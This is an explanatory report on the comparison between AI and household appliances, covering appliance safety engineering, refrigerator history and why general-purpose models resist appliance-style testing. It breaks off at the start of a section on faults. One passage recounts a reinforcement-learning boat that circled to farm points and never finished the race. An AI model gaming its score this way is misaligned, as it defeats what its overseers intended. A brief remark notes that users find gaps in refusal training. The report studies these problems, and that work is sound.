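# Treating AI as a household appliance: the comparison with dishwashers and refrigerators, and where it fails for general-purpose systems

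## Calling AI an appliance: what is claimed, and by whom

Some writers compare AI to a household machine, such as a dishwasher or a toaster, that wants nothing, does the job it was built for, and gives its owner little cause for worry. They hold that AI needs the same sort of care. The best-known version comes from Marc Andreessen, an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist. In June 2023 he published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, predicting great benefits from AI and calling public fear of it a moral panic. He wrote that AI has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Fortune (2023) quoted the line in its report on the essay, and another Fortune (2023) article later that month reported that he described AI as just "a technical development".

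Andreessen argues that fear of a murderous AI rests on a category error. Animals and people have drives, he says, because billions of years of evolution primed them to struggle for survival. AI did not evolve; it is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He compares AI to a toaster to argue that it lacks motives, not that its effects will be small. In the same essay he ranks it with electricity and microchips, and expects it to become the control layer for everything in the world.

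In this report, a tool, such as a hammer, is something that has effects only through a person's use of it, for purposes that person chooses. An appliance, such as a toaster, is a tool for one fixed job, with safety features that let untrained people use it.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument behind such remarks runs roughly as follows.

1. The machine does a job that people gave it.
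2. It works only within limits that its owner sets.
3. It has no aims of its own.
4. Its owner can switch it off.
5. Makers and buyers can shape it to be docile, because they decide which versions to build and keep.
6. So ordinary product safety (sound design, testing, standards, recalls, liability for defects) is enough to keep it in hand.

The argument above is a reconstruction that combines claims from different people. Andreessen claims that AI has no aims and that its owners control it, but he does not mention off switches or docility. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, puts more emphasis on the limits within which a machine works. Andreessen also reaches a different legal conclusion from the one above, because the only danger he concedes in the machine itself is that criminals and hostile governments will use it. In the a16z essay, he proposes enforcing the laws that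 already forbid hacking, theft and terrorism, and using AI for defence.

The third premise alone does not support the conclusion. A lorry has no aims, yet most countries do not let an untrained person drive one on a public road. A toaster is also safe because it does one thing, its metal case contains the heat, and unplugging it turns it off. Someone could therefore agree with Andreessen that AI has no aims and still doubt that the rules for household appliances would be enough for it.

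### What a language model is

The AI in these disputes is now usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers inside the model, many billions in the larger systems.

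Developers set those numbers by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of writing. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty. The model partly learns to mimic the text, but the surest way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to be able to do the sum, so training also teaches it facts and methods.

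A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. To make it useful, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test, a person or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that the higher-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. In the October 2025 keynote transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, likens pretraining to preschool and the later stage to learning how to break problems down and reason through them.

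Engineers choose each part of a toaster for what it does, but developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They choose the training text, the tasks, the scoring and the size of the model, and then test the result to find out what it can do. This matters for the premise about docility, because developers who cannot specify behaviour directly have to shape it through training and check how well the training worked.

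General-purpose AI means an AI system that can attempt a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers never listed. The same model can draft a lease, correct a program and explain a blood test. An ordinary computer is also general-purpose, but somebody has to write a separate program for each use, while the user of a language model just describes the task. In the same keynote, Huang explains this breadth by saying that developers can turn almost anything with structure into tokens, including images, proteins and robot movements, and a model can then learn the patterns in it. A model can also take actions when developers place it in an agent loop, software that carries out the actions the model picks and feeds the results back to it.

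### A description, a forecast and a piece of advice

"AI is an appliance" can be a statement about present systems, a prediction about later ones, or a recommendation about how to build and treat them. Few people who use the comparison distinguish these meanings, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, do so explicitly.

In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) writes that when people design robots, "we are simply building more appliances", and that if someone invented the washing machine today, its makers would market it as robotics. His examples are a robot vacuum cleaner, a cooking robot that sits above the stove, and a robot that folds towels. Each has one job, and the description fits them well. The roboticist Brooks likewise calls current AI and machine learning "just technologies", and points out that astronauts reached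 the Moon and came back without either. He argues this partly on the grounds that such systems are very narrow. General-purpose models are not narrow in that way, so this argument for the comparison has weakened as they have spread.

Other writers make a prediction. Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, a reply to a futurist's article about superintelligence destroying humanity, states that "AI is and will remain a tool." Andreessen's toaster sentence is also a prediction, and he has kept to the idea behind it. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why AI is best understood as code. That AI is code, and presumably will remain so, describes what it is made of. To find out whether it pursues a goal, one would have to observe what it does.

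Advice on how to treat AI is different from a description of what it is. Schnapp wants people to regard robots as "social appliances" that extend human agency, rather than as life forms or servants, because he thinks picturing robots as our doubles leads to bad robots. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, says AI should remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes. Such advice can be sound even where the description is false. Indeed, it makes most sense if AI could become something other than a tool, since otherwise there would be no need to urge that it remain one.

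### Noë's dilemma

The philosopher Alva Noë, of the University of California, Berkeley, used the comparison in a short essay, NHPR's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* (2015). He was responding to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had warned about superintelligent machines and proposed that people make sure such machines have human values. Noë replied that if machines cannot have values, talk of values is out of place and "we're just talking about making safe appliances". If they can, he argued, they have needs, understand those needs and act on them, which makes them persons, and to call for imposing our values on them is to advocate slavery.

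Noë thought the first alternative was true. He said that the singularity, the supposed moment when machines begin building machines smarter than themselves, was science fiction, and that nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. He attributed the intelligence a chess computer displays to its designers.

The dilemma assumes that having values means having needs, that having needs means having interests, and that having interests means being a person. Andreessen makes a similar assumption when he infers that AI has no goals because it is not alive. But there is a third option, in which the first assumption fails. A system might steer towards some outcome, choosing among actions and adjusting when things change, without feeling or needing anything. It would have a goal in the sense that matters for safety, but that alone would not make it a person.

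In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he then worked. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the measure of success. The boat never finished the race. It circled in the middle of the course, repeatedly running over a high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. The program's behaviour was organised around the score, against the wishes of the people who had trained it, though nobody supposes that it felt anything about the barrel.

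Much of the trouble here comes from the words used to describe AI. Bruiger (2018) observes that AI researchers borrowed "goal", "value" and "agent" from conscious human experience, and that reading human meanings back into computer operations makes it harder to find the threshold between a mechanical tool and an autonomous agent. Noë could agree and still call the boat a badly made appliance because it has no feelings. He could fairly use the word this way, but it would then cover any machine without an inner life, however widely it acts and however hard it is to predict. We could not infer from the label whether the safeguards that suit a toaster also suit the boat.

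### An agent, a creature, a worker

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the most widely heard critic of the comparison. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, but AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Harari contrasts AI with Gutenberg's press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. His argument does not depend on AI having feelings, and he said at Davos that there was no evidence that AIs can feel anything. This puts him with the third option and outside Noë's dilemma.

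Margaryan wrote her piece in reply to an earlier statement of Harari's view. She argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, and that machines currently lack these features. Part of the disagreement is over the word "agent", which engineers commonly use for a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what happens. A program can meet this less demanding definition without reflecting on itself, and meeting it is enough to raise doubts about the premises about limits and aims.

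Clark's speech, given in Berkeley in October 2025, has the most dramatic wording. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time the light goes on and the shapes are real. AI, Clark said, is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He worries that developers can neither fully explain nor predict the systems they train, which he describes as "more akin to something grown than something made". He was not claiming that AI is alive, and when asked whether his case depended on AI systems being sentient, he said it did not. By calling AI a "creature", he is mainly disputing the premise that makers can shape the machine as they please. He expects that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, can succeed, though he calls success uncertain.

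"AI is not a tool. AI is work," Huang said in his Washington keynote, in the wording that NVIDIA published. According to the transcript, his reason is that Excel and Word are tools because people use them, while AI systems are workers that use tools themselves. In his example, a robotaxi contains an AI chauffeur, and the car is the chauffeur's tool. This objection has little to do with danger. It contradicts the idea that AI has effects only through a person's use of it, but leaves open whether the worker is docile. Huang also made a commercial point, putting the market for software tools at about a trillion dollars and the world economy that AI workers could serve at a hundred trillion.

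People with a commercial interest in AI take both sides. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, calls AI a machine like any other. Huang, who sells the chips those companies use, says AI is not a tool. Clark, who helps run an AI company, is afraid of what it makes.

### How the comparison affects policy

The choice of comparison has practical effects. In *AI is Like…*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention. Four of them bear directly on the appliance argument.

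| If AI is like… | Policymakers tend to think about… |
|---|---|
| a product | procurement and product-safety regulation |
| a tool | reliability and engineering; no special relation to the AI itself |
| an agent | incentives, conflicts between an agent's goals and its principal's, harm from many agents interacting |
| an animal | who is liable for what it does, and whether it deserves protection from abuse |

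The first row contains the appliance argument's conclusion. Officials who describe AI systems as products imply that existing product-safety law fits those systems. Maas reports that legal scholars object that the product model fails to address risks that arise during a system's development, and that it is poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer injuries.

A comparison can also affect what researchers work on. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected comparing man to machine, and computers came to be seen as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. Researchers turned to the problem of managing large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile,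 the United States put a billion dollars into a military programme to develop thinking machines.

Such effects have limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "beast" group leaned towards policing and punishment, while the "virus" group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. However, a majority in both groups still favoured policing, though it was smaller in the "virus" group.

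Maas declines to say which comparison is right, arguing that a metaphor is never strictly wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That is fair for a figure of speech, but people also use the appliance comparison to argue for what safeguards AI needs, based on features it supposedly shares with a toaster. Whether AI has those features is a question of fact.

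## How dishwashers and refrigerators are kept safe

A dishwasher combines scalding water, mains electricity and corrosive detergent, often in a room with small children. Yet anyone can buy one without training or a licence. Much of its safety comes from engineers' early decision not to build a machine that washes dishes the way a person does.

### The box around the machine

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work successfully. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) explains the idea with a dishwasher. Engineers build a waterproof box that opens and arrange its inside to suit a machine with very limited abilities, rather than building a droid like C-3PO from *Star Wars* to wash dishes at the sink.

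A person does the awkward part by placing each plate in a rack. The dishwasher then sprays its whole interior, so it does not have to find or grip the plates or detect where they are dirty. Its walls make this crude method work, and they also keep hot water off the kitchen floor and away from people nearby.

Floridi separates a task's complexity, the computing steps and memory it takes, from its difficulty, the skill it takes. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, and ironing a shirt is both complex and difficult. He argues that machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so engineers do best when they change the surroundings to make a difficult task merely complex. Nike did this in 2016 with a shoe that tightens itself using a sensor, a motor and a system of cables. A team in Madrid instead built TEO, a robot 1.8 metres tall that can iron a shirt once somebody has laid it on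 the board. Floridi doubted that robots like TEO were the future and expected more box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and deliver ironed ones.

Floridi (2011) points out in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that a dishwasher comes with its envelope, the space arranged so that the machine can work. For factory robots, engineers lay out the building around them. Other settings are much harder to arrange. Floridi thinks a driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport, but not a driverless school bus in his village, which has snow and patchy signals. He also warns that people who extend envelopes into streets and homes may end up adapting themselves to the machines.

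According to Floridi, the more sophisticated a machine's abilities are, the less enveloping it needs to do its job. A dishwasher could not clean anything without its box, so no maker is tempted to leave the box off, and the protection it provides is a side effect. A more capable machine might work well without an enclosure. Its maker would then have to add one purely for safety, at some cost and probably with some loss of usefulness.

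### Five things to know about an opaque machine

In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, Floridi used the dishwasher again, this time to argue that nobody can tell from clean dishes whether a person or a machine washed them, or how. The same difficulty arises with machine learning. A program may be opaque, meaning that it gives good answers but nobody can state the reasons for any one of them. One response is to demand that programs explain their answers, but the ethicist Scott Robbins, in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), prefers to put an envelope around the programs.

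Robbins's reason is that some programs are useful because they do not work with reasons a person could put into words. If a program spots cancerous moles better than dermatologists do, he sees no problem with having no explanation for its diagnoses. He would keep opaque programs out of decisions such as loan approvals, where an applicant who is turned down deserves an explanation. Elsewhere, he holds that an opaque machine is acceptable if people know enough about it to confine it properly. He thus uses the envelope to decide when people should accept machines, whereas Floridi used it to explain when machines succeed.

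He worries that a humanoid dishwashing robot, for example, would keep meeting situations its makers had not foreseen. It might scour a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. It would also share the kitchen with people. And "wash dishes" is a vague instruction for a machine that can move around, since it could include looking for dirty cups throughout the house, putting everything away afterwards, or sweeping up broken glass.

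Robbins says people need to know a machine's training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, meaning the physical or virtual situations the machine can be expected to encounter. He applies the list to a program that classifies moles, though he leaves its boundaries mostly implied. For a dishwasher, the entries follow from how it works.

| | Dishwasher | Mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | none; engineers set the wash programmes | a large number of pictures of moles |
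| Inputs | the chosen programme, water level, temperature, whether the door is shut | a picture of a mole |
| Function | to wash the dishes in its racks | to classify moles |
| Outputs | spraying, heating, draining | "malignant" or "not malignant" |
| Boundaries | the inside of the closed cabinet | pictures of moles like those in the training data |

The items depend on one another. Robbins notes that developers trained skin-cancer programs mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and that the programs do poorly on darker skin. Unless doctors know this, they can't tell which patients such a program is unreliable for, so they won't know to test it before using it on a dark-skinned patient, or to avoid using it at all.

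A strict limit on one item can make up for ignorance about another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only output legal moves. Robbins remarks that it would do no harm even if someone fed it live security-camera footage from all over the world. At the other extreme, he imagines a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers whose inputs and training are completely unknown. It would be acceptable in the closed arena of the television show *Robot Wars* but in few other places.

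Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice pattern suggests a cardiac arrest. A false alarm may send an ambulance on a wasted journey. If the program misses a real case, he argues, the patient is no worse off than without it. That holds only if the operator ignores a negative result. An operator who has learned to trust the program might be slower to act on their own suspicions, and a list of the program's outputs does not show this risk. Knowing all five items makes it possible to ask about such risks, but somebody still has to study how people use the machine.

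Robbins considers it unethical to use a machine when its envelope is too hard to build, as he thinks it is for driverless cars on ordinary roads. He accepts that this requirement would exclude a general AI. He also says that an envelope does not make a machine's purpose good or guarantee that the machine does its job well.

### How engineers assess a machine

Machinery designers work through similar questions before a product goes on sale. Their general method is ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The edition in force, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of them moving, "joined together for a specific application". By this definition, a machine has a definite job. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, lays out the method in five steps.

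1. Fix the limits of the machine, including what people will use it for, the space it needs and how long it should last.
2. Identify the hazards, meaning anything about it that could injure someone or damage their health.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, repeating the process until what remains is tolerable.

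The limits in the first step must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means things the designer did not intend but that people predictably do out of carelessness, haste or curiosity. The assessment excludes illegal misuse, although designers must consider cyberattacks that could make the machine dangerous. For a dishwasher, this exclusion omits little risk, because a criminal can do hardly any harm with one.

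In the third step, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. ISO warns designers not to assume that a risk is low just because few accidents have happened.

In the fifth step, designers first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine. They then put guards around what they could not remove, and finally warn the user about whatever is left. IDEC, a supplier of industrial safety equipment, explains that redesign comes first because only redesign can eliminate a hazard.

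A dishwasher's intended use is washing household dishes with the right detergent. Foreseeable misuse includes opening the door mid-wash, pouring in washing-up liquid, and letting a child lean on the open door. The space to consider is the cabinet, the floor in front of it, and the water and power connections. Seals and hoses wear out over the years. Within these limits, the main hazards are scalds, electric shock, flooding, fire, cuts and swallowed detergent.

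Design reduces some of these hazards. In most dishwashers the force of the water turns the spray arms, so there is no motor-driven blade to catch a hand, and nothing drives the arms once the pump stops. The machine needs hot water, so the designer puts a guard around it. The door is an interlocking guard, which means the dangerous functions cannot run until it is shut, and opening it brings the machine to a safe state. In a typical dishwasher, a switch in the latch cuts off the pump and the heater when the door opens.

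A float in a dishwasher rises with the water and, if the level gets too high, trips a switch that shuts the inlet valve. The valve needs current to stay open, so a power cut also shuts it. A thermostat controls the heater, and a separate cut-out breaks the circuit if the thermostat sticks. Manufacturers address the remaining hazards with warnings in the manual, such as to load knives with their points down and not to leave the door open, where somebody could trip over it.

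The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60335 standards cover household appliances in detail, with part 2-5 for dishwashers and part 2-24 for refrigerators. Test laboratories cause failures on purpose. For example, they run an appliance with its thermostat disabled, or hold the water valve open to see whether the overflow reaches live electrical parts. These tests are good evidence of safety because a dishwasher has a modest number of parts, engineers know how those parts fail, and a laboratory can produce the failures one at a time. The safeguards also do not depend on the wash programme being right. A mistake in the programme may leave the plates dirty, but opening the door still stops the machine.

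ISO has begun to fit AI into this method. Under the 2025 draft, a machine's limits can include the type of data used to train its AI, which is the first item on Robbins's list. The draft also lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of AI as a possible cause of malfunction. ISO's members voted that version down, and a third draft went out for comment in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. An earlier technical report, ISO (2021), covers machine learning only in machinery designed to act within specific limits, and excludes machinery designed to go beyond them with unpredictable effects. The engineer's method starts by fixing the limits, because there is nothing definite to assess without them.

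### What happened with refrigerators

Refrigerators became safe in a much less orderly way than this procedure suggests. A refrigerator circulates a fluid that evaporates inside the cabinet, absorbing heat, and condenses outside it, releasing that heat. In the 1920s the usual fluids in home refrigerators were sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride and ammonia, all toxic. Methyl chloride was especially dangerous because its smell is faint, and leaks killed people in their homes.

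In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, found a substitute called a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. This compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon neither burns nor poisons people at ordinary concentrations. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. By the standards of the procedure above, this was excellent work, because they had designed the hazard out instead of guarding against it.

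The door was a separate danger. Older refrigerators had a mechanical latch that opened only from the outside, and the cabinet was nearly airtight. Children climbed in while playing, sometimes into discarded refrigerators, and suffocated. In 1956 the US Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which banned the shipment across state lines of household refrigerators that could not be opened from the inside. Offenders faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The rule took effect on 30 October 1958 and requires that the door open when pushed from the inside with 15 pounds of force (about 67 newtons). Makers largely replaced the latch with a magnetic seal.

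Katherine Bain and colleagues tested release devices on 201 children aged two to five, in an enclosure built to resemble a refrigerator, and published the results in *Pediatrics* in 1958. Many children tried to turn a release knob as if it were a doorknob, and about a quarter made little or no effort to get out. A door that opens when pushed suits small children's behavior better than a special handle does, but it cannot help a child who does not push. The Act also did not cover latched refrigerators that people already owned, which stayed dangerous until someone removed the door or scrapped them.

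Meanwhile Midgley's safe gas was doing harm that nobody had thought to look for. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

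ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy on the order of 100,000 ozone molecules. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required partial cuts in CFC production, and later amendments required a phase-out. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel estimated that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Many refrigerators now use isobutane, which does not harm ozone but is flammable, so IEC 60335 limits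 the amount in a household refrigerator to 150 grams.

Refrigerators were only part of the cause. In the early 1970s spray cans were the largest use of CFCs, and air conditioning, foam and industrial cleaning used them too. A single refrigerator held perhaps a couple of hundred grams of CFC refrigerant and harmed nobody in the house. The damage came from a very large number of products working as intended, and testing one refrigerator in a laboratory would not have revealed it. ISO 12100 still does not cover environmental harm, although a note in the 2025 draft suggests that the same process could work for it.

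People who call AI an appliance usually have in mind the product of decades of redesign and regulation. Makers sold refrigerators with latches instead of magnetic seals for years before Congress intervened. CFCs caused a harm that no buyer could have noticed or avoided by choosing a different model, and it took an international treaty to deal with it.

### What "safe as an appliance" means

Jason Crawford's *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (2023) sorts technologies into four levels by how much care their use demands, which makes the comparison more precise.

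| Level | How safe it is | Who may use it | Crawford's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody can use it safely | generally no one | the most dangerous pathogens and weapons |
| 2 | safe only with great care | trained professionals | power plants, airliners |
| 3 | safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | anyone, perhaps with a licence | cars, taking prescription drugs |
| 4 | nobody can cause serious harm with it | anyone, with no special measures | many household technologies |

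Crawford calls the scale oversimplified and stresses that safety is a property of a technology together with the laws and customs around it. Refrigerators are an example, since they needed a law before they were fit for a house with children. The scale also misses the kind of harm CFCs did, because it grades a technology by what can go wrong when someone uses it. A refrigerator full of CFCs would have passed at level 4 while the world's stock of such products was thinning the ozone layer.

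Calling AI as safe as a dishwasher puts it at level 4, where even a malicious user can do little harm. Crawford thinks it would be hard to make AI itself this safe, and that the world would instead have to strengthen its defences against the people misusing it. Andreessen likens AI to a toaster, but he concedes that it can be misused, so he does not claim level 4 either. That puts AI at level 3, along with cars, for which most countries require a driving test, a licence and registration.

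## One fixed job compared with open-ended use

A car is much more dangerous than a dishwasher, but it also has one job. An examiner can therefore check in under an hour whether someone can drive, and engineers know to test the brakes and steering. General-purpose AI has no single job, so it lacks the starting point for the appliance engineer's whole procedure.

### Robbins's five items for a general-purpose model

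For the language models that companies sell in 2026, Robbins's list of what people should know about a machine comes out roughly like this.

| | What anyone can write down | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | text, computer code and images in enormous quantities, plus practice tasks | the detail; outsiders see at most a summary |
| Inputs | any text, and usually pictures and documents | what the text and pictures will contain |
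| Function | whatever the user asks for | a definite job |
| Outputs | any text, including working programs, and any action that attached software allows | what people or other programs will do with it |
| Boundaries | none in the model itself | the situations it will meet |

Makers of general-purpose models know the training data better than outsiders do, but no one has read more than a tiny part of it. The biggest problem for the comparison with appliances is that these models have no defined function. Robbins points out that a defined function lets people test whether a machine works. A mole classifier is good if it sorts moles correctly. For general-purpose models, developers rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that each measure one kind of work. A buyer can learn little from high scores in programming and law about how well a model will do a job that no benchmark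 covers.

Robbins expected a general AI to fail his test, because "general is the opposite of precise". He meant a machine that outperforms people at almost everything, and in 2019 he compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. But today's models fit much of his description, since they attempt many tasks and accept unlimited inputs. He had already seen a small version of the problem in the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker with the slogan "just ask". In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had mistaken parts of the conversation for a series of commands, but this explanation did not help other owners prevent a repeat.

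Strict limits on output, like AlphaGo's, can still help. Robbins also imagines a program that may draw on any data but can only advise its user whether to wear a jacket. Developers can build products like this around a general-purpose model. For example, a company might use a model to sort incoming emails into complaints and everything else, with ordinary software that discards any output except those two labels. The five items describe that product well enough, and "appliance" is a fair name for it. Chat assistants and coding tools leave the function open because their customers pay for open-ended use.

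The same gap prevents a machine designer from completing the first step of a risk assessment, which is to define the limits of the machine. A chat assistant's intended use is whatever the user asks for, its foreseeable misuse runs from cheating in an exam to fraud, and the space to consider is anywhere that somebody acts on an answer. The designer then cannot list the hazards, because they differ from task to task, as with drafting a lease and explaining a blood test. Without a list of uses, nobody can estimate the probability and severity of harm either.

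AI developers commonly start from hazards instead. They pick a few grave ones, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and test for each. This is sensible when a system has no fixed job to start from, but it finds only the hazards that somebody thought of. Someone checking refrigerators in 1930, for example, would not have thought to list damage to the ozone layer.

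### The precedent of the computer

A laptop does not meet the requirements on Robbins's list either. Nobody can name a single function for it or foresee everything people will run on it, yet shops sell laptops to anyone.

The idea behind such machines comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape, each following its own fixed table of rules. He showed that one of them, the universal machine, could do the work of all the others. Its user writes another machine's table of rules on the tape, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the rule that the other machine would apply next, carries it out, and repeats. Because the tape specifies the job, the user can change the job without changing the hardware.

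Turing also proved that no procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a particular symbol. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. So nobody can build a filter that lets through every harmless program and stops every harmful one. People can build filters that stop the harmful programs if they also reject many harmless ones, and app stores work roughly this way.

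The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow made a related argument in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), that computers are harder to regulate than cars. Lawmakers can forbid hands-free phones in cars and the cars will still be cars, he said, but they cannot order a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. He argued that computers are like wheels in this respect, because nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes or the law forbids. Companies that ask for an "appliance", such as a box that only streams music, therefore get a complete computer with hidden software that stops the owner from running anything else. *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012) updates his argument and describes washing machines, phones and cars as having all become "computers in different cases".

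In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compared the Apple II, a computer from 1977, with the first iPhone. The Apple II could run programs written by anyone, and its makers "had no clue how the machine would be used". The first iPhone ran only the software Apple put on it. Zittrain called open machines generative, because outsiders could invent uses for them, and devices like the iPhone tethered appliances, because only the maker could change them, over a network. Openness had also brought viruses, spam and crashes, and he feared that frustrated users would switch to appliances. A critic at the Technology Liberation Front website replied that this was a false choice, since open and tethered devices could coexist.

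Much of this also applies to AI. A model that can find security flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for attackers, and nobody knows how to cleanly remove one use and keep the other. But a language model's reply depends on what the request means, whereas Doctorow's computer executes instructions regardless of their purpose. Developers can therefore train a model to refuse most requests for bomb-making instructions. This gives them a rough version of the machine Doctorow said nobody could build, though determined users keep finding gaps in it.

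Zittrain's two categories also overlap in a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. It is as tethered as the first iPhone, since users cannot alter it, but as open-ended as the Apple II. Locking down a phone limited what it could do because new uses required new programs, whereas a chatbot's users can give it a new job without one.

People have used computers for decades even though nobody can list all their uses, a fact that defenders of the appliance comparison could cite in its support. This works partly because different people check different parts. The chip maker promises that the processor will carry out instructions correctly, and can test this. Whoever writes each program is responsible for what it does. When somebody asks a language model to work out a drug dose, no programmer has written the steps, so nobody has checked them for that job.

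### How many cases there are to test

Suppose a dishwasher has 8 wash programmes, 4 options of which the user picks one, 3 load sizes, and 10 fault states, such as a blocked drain or a stuck thermostat. That gives 8 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 960 combinations. At two hours a run, a laboratory with ten machines could test them all in eight days.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of just 20 words. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years to try them all. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and a laboratory testing a million a second would need about three million years. Real prompts are often much longer. The software also usually picks each token (a word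 or part of a word) partly at random, so testing a prompt once does not show every response it could produce.

A dishwasher's inputs are endless too, since people can stack plates in any number of ways and the water can arrive at any temperature. No laboratory tries every arrangement. Engineers group cases that behave alike and test a few from each group, usually at the extremes. The figure of 960 already depends on such grouping, because three load sizes stand for every possible stack of plates.

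Engineers can form these classes because they know how the machine works. The float responds to the water level, so it makes no difference whether the plates held soup or lasagne. Physical effects also tend to vary smoothly. If a heater's cut-out trips at both 80 and 90 degrees, it will almost certainly trip at 85.

Nobody knows beforehand which prompts a language model will handle in the same way. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can produce different replies, so a tester who has tried one cannot assume the result holds for the other. Details that look irrelevant can also matter a great deal. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that uses unfamiliar puzzles to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it ran inside a special software layer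 and 62.7 per cent inside the benchmark's standard one.

Robots have a similar problem once they are in use. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how the company Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, until a very rough, high-friction carpet tripped it up. The engineers then bought a lot of carpets. They had treated all floors as one class when there were at least two. Part of the problem therefore comes from the robot's open-ended surroundings, and would remain even if people understood the machine perfectly.

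Testers can also draw a random sample of prompts from real use instead of trying to cover every case. If *n* prompts produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million tests without a failure would put it below about three in a million. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily, which may be tolerable for spelling mistakes but not for dangerous medical advice. The estimate holds only while people use the model as they did when the testers took the sample, and it does not account for someone who deliberately searches for a prompt that fails.

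### Faults without a faulty part

When a dishwasher overfills, a repairer looks at the wiring diagram. The float, its switch and the inlet valve control the water level, so one of them is probably at fault, and a few measurements will show which.

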